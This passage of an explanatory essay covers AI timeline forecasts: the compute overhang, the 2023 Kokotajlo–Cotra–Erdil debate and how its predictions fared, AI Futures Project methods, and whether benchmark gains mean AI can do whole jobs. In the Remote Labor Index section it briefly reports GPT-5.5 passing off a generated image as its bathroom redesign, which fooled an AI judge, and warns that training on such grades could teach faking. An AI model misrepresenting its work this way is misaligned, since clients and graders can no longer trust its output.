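With steady growth, the two medians are 17 years apart. With the slowdown, they are 59 years apart, because most of the compute the 5% forecaster thinks is necessary would have to be added after growth has slowed. Nobody can predict chip production in 2095, so the last date isn't a serious forecast. But it shows how a moderate disagreement about the value of ten times more compute can lead one forecaster to expect a wait of years and another a wait of most of a century.

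### How much of the compute overhang is left

Growth can stay near 4x a year only until developers use up the compute overhang. Three possible changes give a rough sense of how much remains. The supply of AI chips would about double if they took up the rest of the most advanced production lines. A company with OpenAI's share of world compute could roughly quadruple that share before it held half of the total. Using half of its research compute for its largest run, rather than a tenth, would also make that run five times bigger.

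Multiplied together, these changes would make the largest run about 40 times bigger, or 1.6 OOMs, on top of the growth in chip production. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since companies also need chips for their customers and for experiments. A company can make each of these changes only once.

Cotra expected spending on compute to grow rapidly from 2020 to 2025 and then slow down. The slowdown she predicted was too early, since OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending in 2026. But spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, and many forecasters now expect growth to slow between about 2028 and 2030.

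### "By 2030 or slower"

This is the basis of an argument by 80,000 Hours, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, that AI will probably either match people at nearly all cognitive work by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. The argument has three premises:

1. AI improves mainly because compute and the research workforce grow, so a breakthrough is most likely while they are growing fastest.
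2. Both are growing very fast now. Total AI compute is growing about 3x a year, and OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025.
3. Neither can keep growing this fast much beyond 2030. Growth in compute may fall to 50% a year, and the field will run out of researchers if it has to double its workforce every one to three years.

These premises imply that the yearly chance of reaching advanced AI is unusually high now and will fall in the 2030s, but not that it is high in absolute terms. The 5% forecaster can accept all three and still give only a 10% chance by late 2029. The argument for short timelines needs a fourth premise, that the next two or so OOMs have a good chance of being enough. 80,000 Hours supports this premise separately by extrapolating trends in revenue and in the length of tasks AI can complete.

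The website very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which transformative AI arrives in the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It says these numbers could easily move by 25 percentage points. If the fast scenario ends in 2029, the odds imply a chance of about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. That drop is much smaller than the 20% forecaster's, from 13% to 4%. The smaller drop makes sense if transformative AI would already be close by 2030, so that even slow growth could be enough to reach it. In that case, though, 2030 matters less than the argument implies.

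### What could weaken the argument

The yearly chance falls in proportion to compute growth only if every OOM is equally likely to be enough, which is an assumption. Kokotajlo's minimum figures are 25% by six OOMs, 50% by nine and 80% by 12. They imply that the chance of each OOM being enough, if the earlier ones weren't, rises from about 5% in the first six to 13% in the next three and 26% in the last three. This rise would partly offset the effect of slower compute growth on the yearly chance.

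The chance per OOM can also fall, because each OOM that passes without transformative AI is weak evidence that the approach doesn't work. Someone who thinks the 20% and 5% views are equally likely starts with a 12.5% chance for the next OOM. After two more OOMs without transformative AI, that chance falls only to about 11%. If the next hundredfold increase in compute didn't produce transformative AI, it would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, unless the models also improved much less than expected.

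80,000 Hours reports that frontier AI companies' revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x so far in 2026. Revenue is now around $100 billion a year, and would reach $10 trillion by around 2030 if it grew 3x a year. That could pay for many more chip factories and power plants. If the extra capacity kept compute growing at 2.5x a year instead of 1.5x, the 20% forecaster's yearly chance would fall to 8% rather than 4%.

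But customers will pay trillions of dollars only if AI keeps getting more useful. 80,000 Hours thinks systems that earned $10 trillion a year would probably be close to doing most remote work. AI companies are therefore most likely to have the money to avoid a slowdown in compute growth if their systems are already near that point. Someone who expects little from the next hundredfold increase in compute should also expect it to bring in less revenue, and should therefore expect growth to slow sooner. This widens the gap between short and long timelines.

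Algorithms might keep improving at the same rate after compute growth slows. If they improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year while compute grows 4x a year. Once compute grows only 1.5x a year, effective compute grows 4.5x. Progress that used to take two years then takes a little over three, and the 20% forecaster's yearly chance falls to about 8%. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the same progress takes almost seven years and the yearly chance falls to 4%. 80,000 Hours similarly estimates three to five years if growth in compute slows, and five to seven if growth in the workforce also slows sharply.

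The argument therefore holds only to the extent that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Researchers need compute for experiments, but even if its growth slowed, they would still have far more of it than they have today.

New methods could also reduce the compute required. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers have recently found a new way to improve AI, such as training models to reason, every one or two years, and have made an advance as fundamental as the transformer about once a decade. It expects this to continue as long as compute and research talent keep growing, so slower growth would probably make new methods rarer too.

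Researchers might still find a better method after the slowdown. Suppose that possibility adds two percentage points a year to the chance of transformative AI, regardless of compute. The 20% forecaster's yearly chance after the slowdown would then be about 6% instead of 4%, and the 5% forecaster's would be about 3% instead of 1%. Roughly two-thirds of that 3% would come from new methods, so for someone who expects little from more compute, the date of transformative AI would depend mostly on when researchers find a better approach, which a forecast of training compute can't predict.

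## Three forecasters who disagreed in 2023, and where forecasts stand now

In November 2023, three forecasters held a three-hour written debate about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated.

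The three agreed about most of the facts. They had all studied compute-based forecasts, and Kokotajlo and Cotra used versions of the same one. Almost three years later, we can check some of their predictions.

### How far GPT-4 was from an AI engineer

Kokotajlo thought he and Cotra differed mainly because he expected transformative AI to need a few OOMs less training compute. He had lost confidence in comparisons with the human brain. He also doubted that a model would need mostly long training examples to learn long tasks. He guessed that it might need only 100 trillion short examples, such as predicting the next moment, plus 100 million examples lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If a short example lasts about a second, each set contains 1e14 seconds, so adding the long examples would only double the total. If the average example had to be long, as in Cotra's medium-horizon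 anchor, the total would be four to six OOMs higher.

Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both points. She thought it was more useful to ask how many steps from "GPT-N to GPT-N.5" transformative AI would take. Each step is about a tenfold increase in training compute. Her forecast therefore depended directly on how much each tenfold increase improves a model, and no longer on what a brain computes.

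Cotra thought more of these steps would be needed than Kokotajlo did, partly because language models were bad at learning new things from the text in front of them. GPT-3, which people had praised for learning to translate from a few examples, had already learned both languages in training and learned from the examples only that it was supposed to translate. GPT-4 could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but was still far worse at this than a person. Models also behaved erratically when given strange or hostile inputs. Cotra compared this with self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed nearly good enough for years but still needed larger models and a lot of engineering to handle rare situations.

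She didn't think either weakness would prevent transformative AI. A model gains a great deal of knowledge in training, and developers can have it write down lessons for later. But she thought the weaknesses meant developers would need more scale, more engineering or both.

Kokotajlo found this plausible in the abstract but less so when he thought about programming, which GPT-4 was already good at. He didn't believe that ten years and four OOMs of training compute separated GPT-4 from a system that could work as a remote OpenAI engineer and think ten times as fast. Cotra answered that four OOMs was less than two GPT generations, and that a gap of that size seemed about right to her. Since 2020, she had repeatedly expected impressive lab results to become valuable products sooner than they did.

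Kokotajlo thought products were arriving slowly because they take a lot of work to build, so the delay was weak evidence about what the models could do. He argued that an AI company could use an imperfect AI engineer internally long before anyone had turned it into a product the public would buy. Cotra agreed with that, but she still expected that companies would need time to rearrange their work around the new systems before they got anything like a tenfold speedup.

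This disagreement is still unresolved. No company can yet replace its engineers with AI, and if the forum guess is right, the largest runs of 2026 are only 1.7 OOMs beyond GPT-4. Four OOMs beyond GPT-4 would be about 2e29 FLOP. If AI becomes able to replace engineers in 2028, with runs of about 1e28 FLOP, the gap will have been 2.7 OOMs, and Kokotajlo will have been right that it was less than four.

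### From a factor of two to nine years

Habryka suggested that the compute overhang exaggerated the disagreement, since growth slows once it runs out.

Cotra expected companies to be spending tens of billions of dollars on a single training run within three to four years. She gave about a 25% chance that AI could do 99% of remote jobs by then. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the overhang would be enough. Cotra described their difference as a factor of two, or "literally one bit of evidence", and said it was hard to argue about something so small. Going from 25% to 50% actually triples the odds, which takes about 1.6 bits of evidence, but that is still a small amount.

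Her median is nine years later than Kokotajlo's. Her 25% chance within three and a half years works out to about 8% a year. To reach 50% only after 13 years, the yearly chance has to fall to about 4% once the overhang is gone. If it had stayed at 8%, her median would have been between eight and nine years. So about half of the gap comes from the slowdown she expected in compute growth, and the other half from her lower chance of early success.

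### Erdil's median world

In the middle of his range, Erdil expected training runs to reach 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in perhaps five to ten years, after which supply limits would make further growth increasingly hard. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly as compute growth slowed. He thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, in five years, and that a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year in ten. The AI industry would be valuable in the way today's technology industry is, but it would not transform the economy.

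He didn't think 1e30 FLOP would be enough to train systems that could substitute for people in most jobs. He expected systems trained with that much compute to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others, and mentioned reports that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses. As engineers, these systems might lose track of long chains of thought, fail to fix complicated code or have poor instincts about which research to pursue.

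Kokotajlo agreed that current systems had all of these faults. He expected the faults to shrink quickly and thought an AI without good research instincts could still speed up research a lot by doing the engineering. Cotra found Erdil's scenario plausible. She gave a 15% chance to that scenario or something slower, and a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's scenario or something faster.

Cotra's median was 13 years away, so she, like Erdil, thought that AI would probably not be able to do 99% of remote jobs within ten years. They disagreed about how long the wait would be if 1e30 FLOP turned out not to be enough, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't simply reflect Erdil expecting less from each OOM.

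### Doubt about the whole approach

Erdil gave only a 50% chance that, in 30 years, he would think a compute-based model such as Tom Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. He said his forecast would have roughly matched Cotra's if he had been sure of the model. If the model was missing something important, he saw no other clear path to general AI and expected a much longer wait.

A simple calculation shows how much this doubt could matter. If Cotra's yearly chance stayed at 4% after the overhang, her forecast would reach 84% after 40 years. Suppose Erdil accepted that forecast with 50% confidence and otherwise gave a 16% chance within 40 years:

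chance within 40 years = 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 16% = 50%

His median would then be 40 years, which matches the median he gave. If he became 90% confident in the compute-based model and changed nothing else, including his view of what ten times more compute achieves, his median would fall to about 15 years.

Doubt about the model doesn't fully explain why Cotra gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2027 and Erdil gave 6%. He must also have been somewhat more pessimistic about the next few years, or had a stricter idea of what counts as AGI.

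Erdil cited one of his own mistakes as a reason for his caution. He had once thought the computation done by evolution was a solid upper limit on what AI would need. He later realised that the estimate ignored a selection effect, because people can only ask the question on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, perhaps by luck. The correction turned out to be too small to matter, but because he had missed it, he expected to be missing other things.

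Cotra thought compute deserved more than 50%. The idea that AI improves with more compute covers many routes, from language-model agents to simulated evolution, and she thought it was the only approach that had brought earlier forecasters, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, close to the right dates. Erdil understood that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain by about 2010. He pointed out that if it happened in 2037, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 22.

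Erdil accepted that more compute would keep making AI more interesting, but he didn't think this showed that AI would come to replace people. When Kokotajlo asked why that should take another 30 years after 2030, and not three or 300, Erdil said he was giving the odds at which he would bet. He gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175. This wide spread fairly reflects how little anyone knows, but because no model produced the odds, it is hard to say how much any new result should change them.

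Erdil said one result would move him substantially towards Cotra's view. Cotra imagined training an AI to learn new video games, using platform games and visual novels, and then giving it a first-person shooter, a type of game it had never seen. He wanted to see such an AI play decently by 2025 after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Cotra leaned slightly against expecting such broad transfer within the next decade. She thought AI could speed up research without it, by being trained for programming as thoroughly as evolution has prepared grizzly bears for catching salmon.

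### Adding years or multiplying them

Cotra also thought Kokotajlo's dates didn't allow enough for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil said the same about Cotra's dates.

To allow for unforeseen delays, Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast, while Erdil would normally multiply the forecast by some factor. The choice hardly matters for a four-year forecast, since adding three years gives seven and doubling gives eight. For Cotra's 13-year forecast, the results are 16 and 26.

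Kokotajlo argued that projects run late because people imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong. Extending a measured trend doesn't involve that mistake, so nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in computer chips to allow for delays. He thought very short timelines depended on imagined steps, while longer ones relied more on trends. He could easily picture AGI arriving in 2025, so he had already doubled that wait to get 2027. He would consider adding a few more years, but not 15.

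Cotra's objection applied more specifically to short forecasts. She argued that if an event is predicted to be only four years away, almost any uncertainty pushes the forecast later, because there is little room for it to move earlier. Erdil asked why this wouldn't also apply to 20 years. Cotra said it might, but that many more large, difficult changes to society had taken 20 years than four. A commenter on the debate added that unknown factors can speed things up as well as slow them down, so they should widen a forecast in both directions.

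Events since then fit Kokotajlo's distinction fairly well. His AI Futures Project compares real progress with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. By mid-2026, progress had run at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Forecasts that simply extended trends, such as those for the ECI and METR's time horizon, have mostly been too slow.

### What each would have needed to see

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026. He asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen.

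| Stage | Date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the debate | November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A larger model can operate a computer | early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Developers train it as a general-purpose agent | mid-2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A still larger model plays some games decently at first try | early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions of people treat it as a coworker, and it roughly doubles AI researchers' productivity | mid-2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
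| AI does nearly all of its developer's research | early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's estimate rises fairly evenly because she found the whole story plausible and was mostly unsure whether each stage would need more compute or work than Kokotajlo allowed for. Erdil's estimate jumps from 30% to 95% at the last step because he couldn't imagine an AI that did all the work of an AI company without being generally intelligent. He said he might hardly change his estimate if the AI did only the company's research.

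Kokotajlo and Erdil revisited the scenario in 2026. Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached the coworker stage, some months late, though without a model that truly keeps learning as it works. He later said the world was closer to that stage than to the previous one, but had not clearly reached it. He also pointed out that the scenario had never been his median forecast, which was about a year slower.

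If the coworker stage had arrived, Erdil's table implied a 30% chance of AGI within the next few years. He didn't believe that, and concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive in 2023. He placed actual progress at around the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected, and said his median forecasts had been too pessimistic because he was hedging against a bottleneck in the current approach. In 2023, he had correctly warned that the stages were too vague to judge later.

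### How the expectations turned out

Several of the other expectations are easier to check.

| Expected in November 2023 | By whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold in about five years | Erdil | Gold in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026 |
| One AI company earning around $30 billion a year in ten years | Erdil | Anthropic reached that annualised rate in early 2026 |
| Runs of 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in five to ten years | Erdil | About 1e27 in 2026 on the forum guess, with 1e28 likely in 2028 |
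| Runs costing tens of billions of dollars in three to four years | Cotra | A run of 2e28 FLOP in 2028 might cost about $6 billion |
| Algorithms doubling effective compute each year | Erdil, with the others agreeing | Central estimates of 3x to 6x a year |

The two milestones Erdil put dates on arrived in a quarter to a third of the time he expected. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, reports that every AI system failed the hardest problem at the 2025 IMO. Its post *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a year later, several systems solved all six problems.

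The revenue result needs some caution because the figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12. By that measure, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached only $30.5 billion in December 2025, and Anthropic alone reached $30 billion a few months later. Even if we wait for a full year of revenue at that level, Erdil's expectation will have come true in a little over three years instead of ten.

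Erdil's compute forecast looks much better. The largest runs are heading for the slower part of his range, so AI became more capable than he expected without using more training compute than he forecast. The three forecasters' shared guess about algorithms probably explains much of this. Algorithms that double effective compute each year multiply it by 8 in three years, while a rate of 3x to 6x a year multiplies it by 27 to 216. Developers also found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve models at little extra cost, which none of the three discussed.

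Neither milestone tests Erdil's main claim, though, because his forecast included both Olympiad gold and $30 billion in revenue at a time when AI still couldn't replace most workers. Their early arrival is good evidence that he underestimated the speed of progress, but weaker evidence that the faults he worried about will disappear.

Cotra thought companies would be close to exhausting the overhang by about 2027, but final training runs have stayed far cheaper than she expected. Companies still have room to make their largest runs bigger, so the slowdown that pushed her median back should come later than she assumed.

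### How the three have changed their minds

In early 2025, Erdil shortened his median timeline from 40 years to 30, or about 2055. He said revenue growth had impressed him most. Revenue and progress in mathematics had exceeded his expectations by a factor of two or three, but he didn't cut his forecast by that much because progress on staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently was still roughly on trend.

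Kokotajlo replied that this trend was itself fast. METR's time horizon was then about 40 minutes and doubling roughly every 200 days, so he thought that in about four years AI might do a day's autonomous work as well as a professional. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon passed a working day in February 2026, by METR's looser standard of 50% success.

The two also discussed a bet about whether AI assistants could substitute for machine-learning engineers. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for experiments. He thought AI would probably be able to build and run most of them within four years, leaving him to design them and interpret the results. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years.

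Cotra shortened her timelines substantially by early 2025. Around the time of the debate, she had started funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected models to master these tasks in two to three years, about as long as they had taken with the MATH benchmark. After a year, they seemed on course to do it in one to one and a half years. Her new timelines were close to those of Ryan Greenblatt, who had described his as the geometric mean of hers and Kokotajlo's from the debate. Those were 13 and 4 years, which gives a mean of about seven.

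One commenter doubted that agents were already doing tasks that take people several hours. In tests of OpenAI's o1 on hacking problems, existing models had failed all ten attempts at almost every problem that took people more than 40 minutes. Others replied that those were the times of the fastest teams in competitions, so typical professionals would have taken much longer.

Cotra had also wrongly expected that by the time agents could do hour-long programming tasks, she would have an assistant that could book flights and shop for her. She was getting almost no use from agents, and said she sympathised with people who found talk of imminent superintelligence hard to believe. Kokotajlo cared less about the lack of such an assistant, because he expected useful personal assistants only a year or two before superintelligence.

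For 2025, by contrast, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, but she predicted that the three companies' combined annualised revenue would reach only $17 billion, little more than half of the actual figure. She forecast an ECI record of 169 for the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September. In August 2026, she judged that AI was reaching her January milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was far ahead of schedule in mathematics but only about on schedule in organising events.

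Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She thought this was much more likely within three to five years. Her 2023 median for a different milestone, automating 99% of remote jobs, was 2036. Someone who expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 will usually expect the remote jobs to follow well before 2036.

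Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier. In early 2025, his median for AGI was still 2027. According to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with his colleague Eli Lifland, the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He later moved to late 2029 for an automated coder, which is an easier target than AGI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028.

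He made that last change partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than he expected. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he now assumes, that reduction alone makes the date about six months earlier.

### The AI Futures Project's current method

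The AI Futures Project no longer relies only on time horizons. Its preferred method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x now, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20x when AI can replace the programmers. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. AI would reach that point in the first half of 2028.

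The forecast date depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from that value would delay the date to about 2030. Anthropic employees estimated 4x in a survey, which would bring it forward to late 2027.

A third method uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, and became slightly more confident. I would be more convinced if the methods were more independent.

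The agreement is weak support because all three methods feed into the same model of compute and research, and the forecasters used their judgment to choose the inputs. They acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

The model also assumes that each OOM of training compute adds a constant number of ECI points, and that better algorithms add further points each year. In the model, the index is currently rising by about 15 points a year. If returns to compute fell, the model's dates would be too early.

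Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the first-quarter update. He adds time to the model's output for unknown problems and for shortages of training data. He also added time in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone and he chose 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also adjusted his model's output. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland and Halstead both made the kind of allowance that Cotra had asked Kokotajlo to make in 2023.

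These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should add time to all of them.

### Current positions

Some of the remaining disagreement is about the milestone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could maintain itself and keep growing if every person died, which requires factories and power plants as well as software. According to the magazine's introduction, Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

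The table gives the latest stated dates. The AI Futures medians are from April 2026, and the group says its timelines have shortened slightly since then.

| Who | Milestone | Date | Expected gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Constant ECI points per OOM |
| Lifland, AI Futures | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Constant ECI points per OOM |
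| Halstead, AI Futures | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Constant ECI points per OOM |
| Cotra | Full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026, much likelier within three to five years | |
| 80,000 Hours | Transformative AI | About 40% in the next few years, another 30% before 2036 | Much slower progress if compute growth slows around 2030 |
| Erdil, early 2025 | 99% of remote jobs | Median about 2055 | In 2023, he thought 1e30 FLOP would probably not be enough |
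| Ord | Appreciably slower AI progress | From 2027 | Ten times more RL is worth only about twice as much pretraining |

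## Whether higher scores mean AI can do whole jobs

Anyone who expects AI to do nearly all remote jobs by about 2030 has to assume that gains on benchmarks carry over to long, ill-defined work. A benchmark task usually comes with complete instructions and a result that somebody can check. Workers also have to figure out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and remember why they made a decision months ago. If the gains don't carry over, AI trained with a thousand times more compute could get excellent benchmark scores while people still do most jobs.

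Forecasters often leave this assumption unstated. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi reconstructs the usual reasoning, which is that AI keeps succeeding at new kinds of task, so current research will soon produce AI that succeeds at truly novel ones too. That follows only if AI's successes have been spreading towards more novel and creative work, and Tsvi asks why anyone should expect that to continue. Abram, his opponent in the debate, answers that when old methods reached a limit, developers added new ones, first training on human feedback and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He expects more such changes because researchers who fail to fix a weakness can try again.

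### Work that is hard to score

RL is harder to apply to ill-defined work because nobody can check the result quickly. A company may wait two years to find out whether it built the right product. Pretraining data also contain few examples of such work, as 80,000 Hours points out.

Developers could use AI models as graders, but recent evidence suggests this is harder than it sounds. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. As described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers later built an AI judge for an update and tuned it to match the human verdicts on older models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's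 automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

The judge failed partly because checking this work properly means opening it in professional software, which agents still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered, but its actual 3D model was crude. A model trained on such a judge's grades might learn to produce more fakes. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI grading could be somewhat useful in training.

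Slow progress on the ill-defined part of a job limits the value of fast progress on the rest. Suppose a software engineer spends half the week writing code, and AI makes that half ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 weeks, so the engineer can do only about 1.8 times as much work in a week.

Current models also learn little from doing a job. After a year in a job, a person knows which shortcuts cause trouble. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use only what it learned in training and what it can read while it works. 80,000 Hours cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI won't learn most jobs without a breakthrough in how models learn from experience, but thinks more pretraining and longer inputs might be enough.

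### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are also difficult because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right and can't repair mistakes, then:

chance of finishing n steps = p^n

Even finding and booking a hotel takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

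| Success on each step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step by only nine points, from 90% to 99%, therefore turns it from one that fails at most bookings into one that completes most of them. Someone who counted only completed bookings might see little progress for years and then a lot at once.

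The table also supports the view that the last improvements take a lot of compute. A task with ten times as many steps requires an error rate ten times lower for the same chance of success, so an agent that can reliably book hotels needs two more tenfold cuts in errors before it can reliably finish a 2,000-step project. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that ten times more training compute makes the tasks a model can complete 2.8 times as long. At that rate, each tenfold cut takes about 2.2 OOMs of compute, and two take 4.4, more than a thousandfold increase. If errors fell only as fast as reducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, by 29% per OOM, one cut would take almost seven OOMs. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed in each case.

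The calculation underestimates agents that can correct their own mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, notices 90% of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once. Its success rate per step rises to 98.1%, and it finishes 20 steps 68% of the time instead of 12%. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, and that results improved when a second agent criticised each draft. Better checking may therefore provide some of the missing reliability without a much larger model.

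### Erdil and Barnett on agency

Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, argued about these weaknesses in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a March 2025 podcast episode. Erdil's median estimate was that economic growth would exceed 5% a year in about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Much of the discussion was about agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change.

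Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and then mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such domains were left, AI might master them all within 10 to 15 years.

Erdil replied that those three successes had taken about nine OOMs of compute over roughly a decade. He expected only a little more than three further OOMs by 2030, after which growth would probably slow. That might be enough for one more domain, which he guessed would be something like handling long documents or working with images and sound, rather than agency. Barnett called this a very good point.

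The comparison depends on whether Erdil counted raw or effective compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, training compute grew about 4x a year over the past decade, or six OOMs in total. Nine OOMs is closer to the growth in effective compute, while "a little more than three" by 2030 looks like a figure for raw compute. If the past figure is six, each domain took two OOMs, and the growth expected by 2030 would be enough for one or two more domains. That slightly supports Barnett's view, though domains aren't natural units and the next one may need more or less compute than the last.

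Erdil also argued that agency would be difficult because evolution has probably optimised people for abilities that nearly everyone has, which makes those abilities harder for AI to match. People differ enormously at chess, and computers needed about five orders of magnitude of extra compute and better software to get from a club player's level to a world champion's. People differ much less at handling objects or carrying out everyday plans, and economists and AI researchers may overlook these abilities because they are so common.

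He also thought agency was improving far more slowly than mathematics. Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it could probably have told a human player what to do. When something unexpected happened, models sometimes concluded that the game was broken, though they had only gone through the wrong door.

Length alone didn't explain such failures. In one short puzzle, a password was in one of several numbered files, and the model had to pay for every command. The instructions stated that if a file was empty, every lower-numbered file was empty too. So the password had to be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random.

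Barnett accepted most of these examples but expected developers to fix the failures within a few years, since models had quickly mastered one supposedly difficult test after another. Erdil thought developers were often replacing one set of puzzles with another that a person would find no harder. He rejected comparisons of successive models to a toddler, a student and a PhD, because a model can pass graduate exams and still fail at something a child can do.

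Barnett thought the crux was transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Language models turned out to have much more transfer than he would have expected before they existed. Erdil replied that models trained to solve mathematics problems hadn't become good at inventing interesting new definitions, even though they knew far more mathematics than any one person.

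Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens showing models carrying out plans and doing work could easily be enough to fix much of the problem with agency. But nobody had those data or knew what they would cost to produce. More compute would help mainly by allowing experiments that might lead to a new training method. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade, or 20% to 25% if compute-based forecasting was basically right.

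### Tests built from professional work

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three tests that resemble paid work more closely than exams do.

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
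| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

The scores aren't directly comparable because in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, while in APEX-Agents an AI checks the work against a list of required facts. Even so, the shortest tasks were not the easiest. In APEX-Agents, the agent must find the relevant documents among unrelated files, as it might at a real company, while GDPval supplies only what the agent needs. APEX-Agents' designers also selected tasks that models found difficult.

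The Remote Labor Index has since provided some of the best evidence that AI is improving at realistic work. According to The Decoder, its projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard at the test's launch in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. (Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%.)

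Some of the increase came from better testing conditions. Early agents had one hour and little relevant software, while the latest ones have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and more software, so better models probably account for much of the rise. Fable 5 still fell short on five out of six projects.

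On this test, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They finished some long programming and digital art projects in minutes but still couldn't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music. METR's time horizons therefore can't be applied to freelance work in general. The reliability arithmetic is also limited, because an agent that lacks one necessary skill will fail however few steps the project has.

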